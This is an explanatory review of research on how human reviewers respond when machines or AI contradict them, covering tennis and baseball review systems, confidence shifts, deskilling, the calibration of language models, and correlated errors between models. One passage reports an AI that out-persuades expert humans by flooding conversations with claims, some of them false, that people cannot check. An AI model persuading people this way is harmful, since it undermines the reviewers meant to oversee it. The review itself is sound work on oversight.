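In professional tennis, officials judge whether a ball landed in or out. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have it decided by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of a few millimeters, with the result shown on a large screen. Officials make the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they can't defer to it. But Hawk-Eye can contradict them in public, match after match, and the officials, unlike most overseers, find out at once whether they were wrong.

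In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared 109 matches played before these challenges began with 589 played afterward. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could measure accuracy the same way in both periods. They found that officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in" before the change and 49.0% afterward.

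This shifted errors from wrong "out" calls to wrong "in" calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share that officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Knowing that a machine would correct them evidently did not make the officials careless.

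If an official wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge normally settles the point. If she wrongly calls it out, she stops a rally that should have gone on. The chair umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, and either choice can start an argument.

An official who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should call a ball out only when

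chance that it was out > cost of a wrong "out" / (cost of a wrong "out" + cost of a wrong "in")

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for calling a ball out is 50%. If public review makes a wrong "out" 1.5 times as bad as a wrong "in", the threshold rises to 60%. An official who is 55% sure that a ball was out would have called it out before public review, but with the same confidence she would now call it in. A loss of skill would instead tend to increase errors of both kinds, because officials would see the ball less clearly.

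The study did not measure confidence, so it can't rule out that some officials lost it. An official who doubted her eyes might let play continue, but so might one responding to the consequences of each kind of mistake, and data on calls alone can't distinguish the two. The officials weren't simply avoiding correction, though. Under review, successful challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so officials moved toward the mistake that was more likely to be exposed.

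Individual corrections also affected later calls. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials called "in" more often on close balls later in that match, and after it overturned an "in" call, they did so less often. They reacted more strongly to a wrong "out" call. Overturning an "out" call shifted later calls 11.5 points further toward "in" than upholding one did.

The comparison between periods is weaker evidence because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they had observed both with and without challenges, the difference between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The shifts within matches don't depend on that comparison, although players choose which calls to challenge.

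### Baseball umpires in 2026

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final ruling. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026.

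They separated where umpires drew the edge of the zone from how sharply they applied it:

chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + α)/σ)

Here *d* is how many inches inside a fixed reference edge the pitch crossed. A larger α means the umpire's own boundary lies farther outside that edge, and a smaller σ means calls switch more abruptly from ball to strike. An umpire who changes her rule but sees just as well would have a different α and the same σ, while worse eyesight would increase σ.

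In 2026 the boundary of the umpires' strike zone moved inward by more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted, especially at the bottom and outside edges, while the sharpness of their calls stayed on its existing trend. For four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the reference zone, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They called balls on 15.4% of pitches just inside it, which was almost unchanged. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrongly called strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2% of pitches just outside the zone, while wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1% of pitches just inside it.

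These changes can't all be attributed to the challenges. The league also changed its definition of the strike zone in 2026, and the study judges calls from every season by the new definition, so some of the earlier "errors" were calls that followed the zone as umpires then understood it. Umpires may have moved their boundary because the league moved the official one, and they would probably have done so even without fear of a public reversal.

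Umpires' responses to individual rulings are easier to link to the machine. When the system overturned a call because the umpire's zone was too small, the zone expanded for the rest of the game, compared with games where the system had upheld a similar call. After the opposite correction the zone shrank, but this could be chance. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. If repeated correction gradually reduced umpires' trust in their own judgment, one might expect some of the effect to carry over.

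The feedback umpires receive is accurate but unrepresentative. By late August the system had overturned 4,525 of 8,447 challenged calls, or 53.6%. Players lose a challenge when they are wrong, so they have good reason to save their challenges for calls they expect to be overturned. The radiologist in the earlier example would get a similarly distorted picture if her hospital checked only the scans on which she and the software disagreed. She would be told she was wrong on 68% of those scans, though she reads 90% of all scans correctly.

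## Does AI advice make people doubt themselves?

An AI that often contradicts a reviewer could make her less sure of her own judgment, so she would accept more of its suggestions. If some of them turned out badly, she might take this as further proof that she isn't good at the work, and the bad advice would then make her defer even more. Experiments support parts of this hypothesis, but several have found that people become more confident with AI advice.

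### Chess players who blamed themselves

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran an early experimental test of the hypothesis in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. They had 100 people solve 30 chess puzzles online. In each puzzle, the participant chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose a final move. A good suggestion was the best move on the board, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always put the player at a disadvantage. After the first 20 puzzles, the share of good suggestions changed without warning. It fell from 80% to 20% for half the participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the other half.

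After each puzzle, participants learned whether their final move was advantageous. They then rated their own skill at making chess moves and the AI's, each on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of how good and bad experiences changed these two ratings, and examined how the ratings related to whether participants accepted the AI's suggestions.

Chong and colleagues found that participants' decisions to accept or reject the AI's moves depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. Poor AI performance lowered that self-confidence. The researchers conclude that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and entered a "vicious cycle" of relying on it.

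The feedback helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a player picks a good move, switches to the AI's bad one and reads that her final move was disadvantageous. She never learns that her first move was good, because the researchers recorded its quality but did not show it to her, according to their data article, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023). She does learn that the AI's suggestion was bad and that she failed to see this, so she can reasonably think less of her own chess, but she is mistaken to respond by following the AI more.

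The experiment doesn't show that contradiction alone causes doubt. Participants only had to know the rules of chess, and even an AI that suggests the best move will often contradict a weak player, yet it was the poor AI that lowered self-confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to negative feedback on bad final moves, which the worse suggestions made more common.

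If so, the spiral depends on the kind of feedback people get. When a question has two possible answers, people who learn that their final answer was wrong can also tell whether their first one was right. Participants in the Jones experiments had this information, and over their first four conversations they became less willing to follow an AI that was always wrong. A chess player does not have it, and neither does a programmer who replaces her own fix with the AI's and sees it fail, unless she goes back and tests hers.

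The chess result has not held in every study. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the same team had people design a truss, a load-bearing framework of connected bars. Participants' self-confidence at first did not depend on the AI's accuracy, but it then fell when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, found that people blamed themselves less for following a wrong suggestion from a computer than one from a person. That doesn't directly contradict the chess result, since people can blame themselves little for a decision and still conclude that they are bad at the task.

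The link from low self-confidence to accepting more advice has firmer support. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) also identifies self-confidence as key to whether people accept an AI's recommendations. But confidence in the AI usually matters too. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request a plan written by ChatGPT. In their statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of requesting the plan about fivefold, while an equal rise in confidence in the AI increased them about fivefold. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people had little basis for judging the chess AI because it offered moves without reasons.

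### Borrowing the AI's confidence

An AI can also change people's confidence by displaying its own. Li and colleagues asked 270 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and showed an average confidence of 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right 64% of the time. In every round they recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, and in the AI round they did so before seeing the AI's prediction.

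During the AI round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average, and part of this shift remained in the last round, after the AI was gone. Among people who received no feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by about half a standard deviation in the AI round and was still 0.4 standard deviations smaller in the last round. Among those who learned after every case whether they had been right, the gap shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations in the AI round, and no significant shift remained in the last round. A third of the participants only watched the AI make the decisions, much like the supervisor of an automated system, and there was no sign that the shift was different for them.

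For most participants, moving toward the AI's level of confidence meant becoming more confident. In the AI round, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident on average than the AI. Of these, 201 were already overconfident, so the shift took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. Before the AI appeared, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the two later rounds.

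Borrowed confidence should work against the spiral, because a person who feels surer of her answer is less likely to give it up. Among participants who could revise their answers, those whose confidence matched their accuracy worst rejected more correct advice but switched less often from a right answer to a wrong one. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to confidence that had risen too far. An overseer with inflated confidence might therefore catch more of the AI's errors but also overrule it more often when it was right.

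The experiment had no group that worked without an AI, and every participant saw the same one. People may simply grow more confident after dozens of similar predictions. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most confident participants became less so, which a general rise can't explain. But people who give unusually high or low ratings in one round often give more ordinary ones in the next, so some convergence might have happened anyway. Giving a second group an AI that was only 60% confident would have been a much stronger test.

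If the effect is real, it could make some experts doubt themselves. A radiologist who is 95% sure on most scans, and correct about 95% of the time, would lose confidence by moving toward an AI that displays 80%. This remains a prediction because only 25 of Li's participants were more confident than the AI during the AI round, and none had been recruited for expertise.

### Does receiving advice raise confidence?

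Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 300 people each planned four events. The researchers randomly chose about half the people to receive ChatGPT's plans for the middle two events. Everyone rated their confidence in planning each event before and after planning it. The researchers conclude that receiving advice raises self-confidence.

Their figures suggest only that advice made unsure people slightly more confident and confident people slightly less so. On average, people with and without advice ended up equally confident, but later ratings followed earlier ones less closely among those who received advice (a slope of 0.68, compared with 0.79 without it). With advice, people who started one standard deviation below average therefore finished about 0.1 standard deviations higher than they would have without it, and those who started one standard deviation above average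 finished about 0.1 lower. The difference in slopes was barely significant (p = .042), and advice had no detectable effect on how confident people felt before the last event, which everyone planned alone.

When these participants received the AI's advice, they also had no plan of their own for it to contradict. In the earlier experiment, where people could decline ChatGPT's plan, those who did gained the most self-confidence. They may have proved to themselves that they could manage without it, or wanted to justify their choice.

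Researchers find a larger effect when they ask people how sure they are of an answer they reached with AI help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose the AI and the questions so that most of the advice would be wrong.

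People declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, but 1% to 8% when its advice was available. This drop was just as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

One of the experiments also measured confidence. People without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right. When the researchers paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people with the AI asked for advice less often and got 17% right, but their confidence barely fell, to 73.5.

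Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants couldn't have known that in advance. Several newer models answered most of the same questions correctly much of the time, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected a good answer. The experiments still show that people readily adopt an AI's confidence without evidence that it is reliable on the question at hand.

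Some people must have given worse answers with the AI than they would have given alone. Across the three experiments that scored correctness, when no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI and 9.2% were right with it. People therefore lost at least two-thirds of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. The researchers did not record anyone's answer before showing the advice, so these losses may not have been harmful reversals, in which someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues note that conflicting information normally lowers confidence, but it's impossible to know how often the advice conflicted with what people already thought.

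Other experiments find high confidence in answers reached with help. In two studies by Fernandes and colleagues (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 2024), as summarized by Koch (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026), people used a language model to solve law-school admission problems. In the first study, they scored about three points above the normal level but overestimated their scores by about four. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* used sports assessments and found that any added information raised people's stated confidence, and that information labeled as coming from an AI raised it more than information labeled as coming from an expert.

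### Confidence in what?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers asked about different things.

| Study | What people rated | When they rated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | Their own skill at chess | After feedback on the final move | Fell when the AI performed poorly |
| Li and colleagues | Their own first answer | Before seeing the AI's prediction on that case | Moved toward the AI's average confidence, usually upward |
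| Li and colleagues | Their final answer | After seeing the AI's prediction | Closer still to the AI's confidence |
| Colombatto and colleagues | How confident they were in planning an event | After finishing the plan | No average effect of advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Their final answer | After answering, with or without access to AI advice | 30 out of 100 without the AI, 76 with it |

In Li and colleagues' study, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's depended on which answer people were rating. Among participants who could revise their answers, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for first answers but only 3.0 for final answers. The person and the AI had agreed from the start on most of those final answers, so the higher confidence was partly justified. But people also switched to the AI's answer in at least six out of ten disagreements, and Li and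 colleagues did not report confidence separately for those cases.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* examines how confident people are after AI advice contradicts them. Participants made their own decision about each pair of faces, then saw AI advice that disagreed with it. Those who correctly kept their answer were more confident than those who ended up wrong, but those who correctly switched to the AI's answer were not.

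Someone who has already committed to an answer may have doubts about giving it up, while someone who sees the AI's answer first may accept both the answer and the confidence with which it is stated. The evidence for this explanation is weak. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points among those who saw a misleading recommendation first and by 17 among those who judged first. But the two groups were about equally confident when they were wrong. Those who judged first were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, not because they had more doubts.

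AI advice can make an expert doubt her first judgment and still leave her more confident in her final one. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure that a mammogram is normal, and the software marks a cancer with 95% confidence. She becomes less sure of her first reading, changes it and signs the new report 90% sure of it. A researcher could find either doubt or greater confidence, depending on whether the question was about her first reading or her final report. Her opinion of her own skill might not change until she learned how several such cases had turned out. None of these research teams measured people's confidence in their first judgment, their final judgment and their own skill together, so how often this sequence happens is unknown.

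A reviewer's confidence when she signs is especially important for oversight. If she defers to the AI but still has doubts, she can ask a colleague to look at the case, but she will see no need to if she has adopted the AI's certainty. The film experiments suggest that people who can see an AI answer seldom admit that they don't know.

### Lost confidence or lost skill?

A reviewer who has worked with an AI for months may doubt herself because her unaided judgment has become worse, in which case her doubt is justified. To distinguish this from a loss of confidence alone, researchers have to test people without the AI and compare their accuracy with how sure they are.

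The most direct evidence on lost skill among doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers performed without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced an AI that points out possible growths, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterward, when they used the AI for some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of those they examined without it, a drop of about a fifth.

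The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups of endoscopists, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could only account for differences the researchers had measured. A comparison over three months also does not show whether the loss lasts, or whether the endoscopists had forgotten how to recognize adenomas or had merely become less watchful.

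Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of whether doctors lose diagnostic skill after using AI. One study with this design is not enough to show that they do, let alone that radiologists or programmers do. Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the benefit while the AI is running. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI assistance raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

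Koch describes a study with a stronger design, a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some of 994 students could use a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with a basic version did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group in later tests without it. A version designed to protect learning greatly reduced this harm. The students' loss was different from the endoscopists'. The endoscopists already had years of experience, whereas the students were still learning, so the basic tutor may have kept them from acquiring the skill.

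The Polish comparison did not measure the endoscopists' confidence. If they felt as sure as before while finding fewer adenomas, they had become overconfident, and a survey looking for lost confidence would have missed it. If their confidence had also fallen, restoring it would have made their calibration worse.

The radiologist from the earlier example was right on 90% of scans and in 32% of her disagreements with the software. If her unaided accuracy fell to 80%, she would be right in only 17% of disagreements. If she always kept her own answer, she would still catch 80% of the software's errors, down from 90%, but she would reject almost five correct answers for every error she caught, up from about two.

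## What makes a confident contradiction hard to resist?

An AI that contradicts a reviewer usually also gives her some support for its answer, such as a confidence figure or an explanation of its reasoning. A second AI may agree with it, and she may expect blame if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these influences in separate experiments. The evidence that people defer to the AI is weaker for stated confidence than for agreement between AIs or a large volume of argument.

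### Stated confidence

People can reasonably treat a colleague's confidence as a clue to her accuracy, because someone who says she is certain has usually seen something she thinks is decisive, and people stop listening to colleagues who are often certain and wrong. An AI's confidence is a similar clue only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Software that shows 80% confidence on every scan and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist can't use that figure to decide which of its contradictions to accept.

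Small errors in calibration can also change who should give way. When answers are yes or no and errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement follows from

odds that the AI is right = AI's odds / reviewer's odds

where each party's odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80% of cases like this one (odds of 4) and the AI states 88% confidence (odds of 7.3). The AI then seems to have a 65% chance of being right. If it is really right only 79% of the time when it states 88% (odds of 3.8), the chance is 48%, and she should keep her answer unless the AI's error would do less harm.

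The 88% and 79% are averages from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on six sets of questions. More confident answers were more often right, but the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, their confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. If a hospital let an AI clear the simple scans and sent the rest to a radiologist, she might therefore get the AI's answers on the scans where it is most overconfident.

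Some newer models do better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated at 95% costs about 0.90, and a wrong answer stated at 25% costs about 0.06. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would average 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, but a model that loses to honest guessing must be very sure of many wrong answers.

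Stated confidence can also be uninformative within one kind of task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was no higher, and in some cases lower, on right answers than on wrong ones. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the figure mainly indicated which model had answered. A model may still contain information about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of this, which their stated confidence barely reflected. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal one improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

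Li's and Marcoccia's experiments showed people taking on an AI's confidence. Higher stated confidence doesn't necessarily make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, and in one experiment it made them less likely to. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 members of the public short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. A fictitious AI rated each account on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own rating on the same 100-point scale. When the AI called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truth end of the scale than the AI's, and the gap widened as the AI became more confident.

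Part of that widening is arithmetic, because someone who ignored the AI and stayed near the middle of the scale would be farther from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the same effect should also have widened the gap for accounts the AI called true, and it did not change significantly there. Participants seem to have followed a confident "true" more readily than a confident "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone, and that many participants overrated their own ability to spot lies.

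Resisting the AI made participants less accurate. With an AI that was right 89% of the time, they would rate a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. They gave no ratings before seeing the AI's, so they may still have moved toward its ratings from a more trusting starting point.

Experts say that their own confidence matters too. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, surveyed 61 British heart specialists, who said they would need to be about 65–69% sure of a diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. If both kinds of error do equal harm, that threshold suits an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time and is too low for a more accurate one. Specialists with more confidence in AI tools set a higher threshold, which Mahdavi and colleagues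 call paradoxical but which follows from the odds formula. Most said they would order more tests, review the data or ask a colleague before giving way, though a survey can't show whether they do so on a busy day.

### Explanations

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer sound more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

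| What the radiologist saw | Model's accuracy | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Gave it when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
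| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The list of five diagnoses was by far the hardest to resist, and most radiologists gave the model's first choice as their own diagnosis when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first choice, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

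They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists detect the model's errors. It did compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with hardly any explanation (25–31%). The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making correct diagnoses more convincing. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses just as often when the reasoning was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%), which would be surprising if they were judging the diagnosis by the reasoning. They may have recognized from the image that the diagnosis was right.

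The formats also differed in which cases the model got wrong. The 30% comes from only four cases. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although it remained significant across all cases after they adjusted for correctness. Nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so none of these figures is a reversal rate.

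### When two AIs agree

Agreement between AIs had a stronger effect in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the team agreed on its own answer to each question, then saw two AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

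Teams got 42.8% of answers right at first and 81.7% after seeing answers from two AIs. They abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

The 1.7% seems to be a share of all the answers that teams first got right, including those that neither AI disputed, so it can't be compared with the three in ten among doctors. The figure for two agreeing AIs is more comparable, because both contradicted the team, and it is still much lower. Trivia players can often tell whether they know an answer, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow may not be able to tell whether they have read it correctly. The players could also discuss the AIs' answers.

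Agreement from one AI could also keep a team from correcting a mistake. When one AI backed the team's wrong answer and the other offered the correct one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The researchers coded the match videos and attributed 54.8% of revised answers mainly to AI agreement, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, 4.4% to explanations, and 2.2% to confidence scores. Ignoring the scores was sensible, since following them gave the right answer only 52.3% of the time.

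Players did respond to explanations in ways they may not have mentioned aloud. They tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right. Of the strongest predictors, only the use of specific evidence from the question was linked to both players' choices and correct answers.

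Agreement between two AIs is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, two AIs are each right on 80%, and her errors are independent of theirs.

| Errors the two AIs share, out of 20 each | Correlation between their errors | Chance they are right when both contradict her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent) | 0 | 64% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 52% |
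| 16 | 0.75 | 35% |
| 20 (all of them) | 1 | 31% |

If the two AIs err independently, the expert should defer to them, even though each is less accurate than she is. If they share every error, the second AI adds no information, and the chance that they are right is still 31%, the same as when only one AI contradicts her.

Real language models are nearer the bottom of the table. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison with the table is rough because forecasting errors vary in size, unlike wrong answers to yes-or-no questions.

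AI models that err together tend to choose the same wrong answer, even on questions with several possible answers. Such questions might be safer if the models erred independently, because they would then often choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%.

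*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or an underlying design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so agreement may not become better evidence as models improve. A reviewer may not know how closely two AIs are related. The trivia players knew their AI teammates only by nicknames, and several of the 16 teammates were built on the same few models.

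### More claims than anyone can check

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, the AI persuaded people to donate 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

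The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Its advantage did not come from sounding more certain, since it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

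These results apply only partly to expert review. A policy proposal has no correct answer, so we can't tell which changes of mind were harmful and which were beneficial. The average shift also doesn't show how many people changed sides, though 48% of those who began opposed to the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). A specialist may know far more than either group, and a programmer can often test a claim by running the code.

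But a specialist also has limited time. If she needed two minutes to check each claim, 37 claims would take more than an hour, and she might accept the conclusion after refuting only a few. In the Jones experiments too, a conversation changed far more answers than a single line stating the supposedly correct answer. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, but this decline would not help a reviewer who approves a change the same afternoon.

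### The cost of standing alone

A reviewer can be fairly sure that an AI is wrong and still accept its answer, because a record of overruling it could count against her later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI, and in the others a sham AI gave the wrong result on 12 of the X-rays. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept in the record in one session and deleted in another. In the last session, the results were kept and the AI also drew a box around any suspicious area.

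| Error when the AI was wrong | No AI | Results deleted | Results kept | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a needless scan (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Missed a cancer (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

The AI's wrong results caused most of the added errors, whether or not the results would be kept on record. Keeping them raised the rate of needless scans by 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and the rate of missed cancers by 6.3 points, which was not. The analysis covered only five radiologists, and these differences amount to about two readings out of 40 and one out of 20. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so a real record might have a larger effect.

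Mock-juror studies suggest that radiologists have some reason to worry. Bernstein led an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged imaginary lawsuits, including one over a missed brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% sided against the radiologist when the case involved no AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when the radiologist had overruled an AI that found the bleed, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same in each case.

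Telling jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan could soften this penalty. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third among jurors given this information. Having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result could also help. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI had correctly flagged the scan, and 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) found against a radiologist who had read it once, after seeing the flag. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when she had also read it beforehand without the AI.

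The penalty may not be limited to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by a drug dose and asked how reasonable the doctor's decision had been. German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in that country's malpractice cases, gave an average of 6.03 out of 7 when the doctor had accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 5.31 when the doctor had rejected it. Lay people in both countries showed the same pattern, as Americans had in an earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

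But a doctor who rejects an AI's advice to use the standard dose also departs from normal care, and that alone could explain the lower rating. If only normal care mattered, however, doctors who rejected an AI's advice to use an unusual dose should have scored higher than those who followed it. The two groups were rated about equally, so the AI's advice seems to have reduced the penalty for unusual treatment.

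The danger for patients comes from the difference between two kinds of blame. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *r* the chance that a court holds the radiologist liable after she wrongly overrules it, and *d* the chance that it does so after she wrongly defers. She lowers her own risk by overruling the AI only when

p < d / (d + r)

If both errors harm the patient equally, the patient is better off when the doctor overrules an AI that is less than 50% likely to be right. With the jurors' 75% for *r* and an equal 75% for *d*, the doctor's own threshold for overruling the AI would also be 50%. But a patient who gets needless treatment, or misses useful treatment, may never find out that the AI was wrong, so *d* could be lower. If *d* were only 10%, the doctor's threshold would fall to about 12%.

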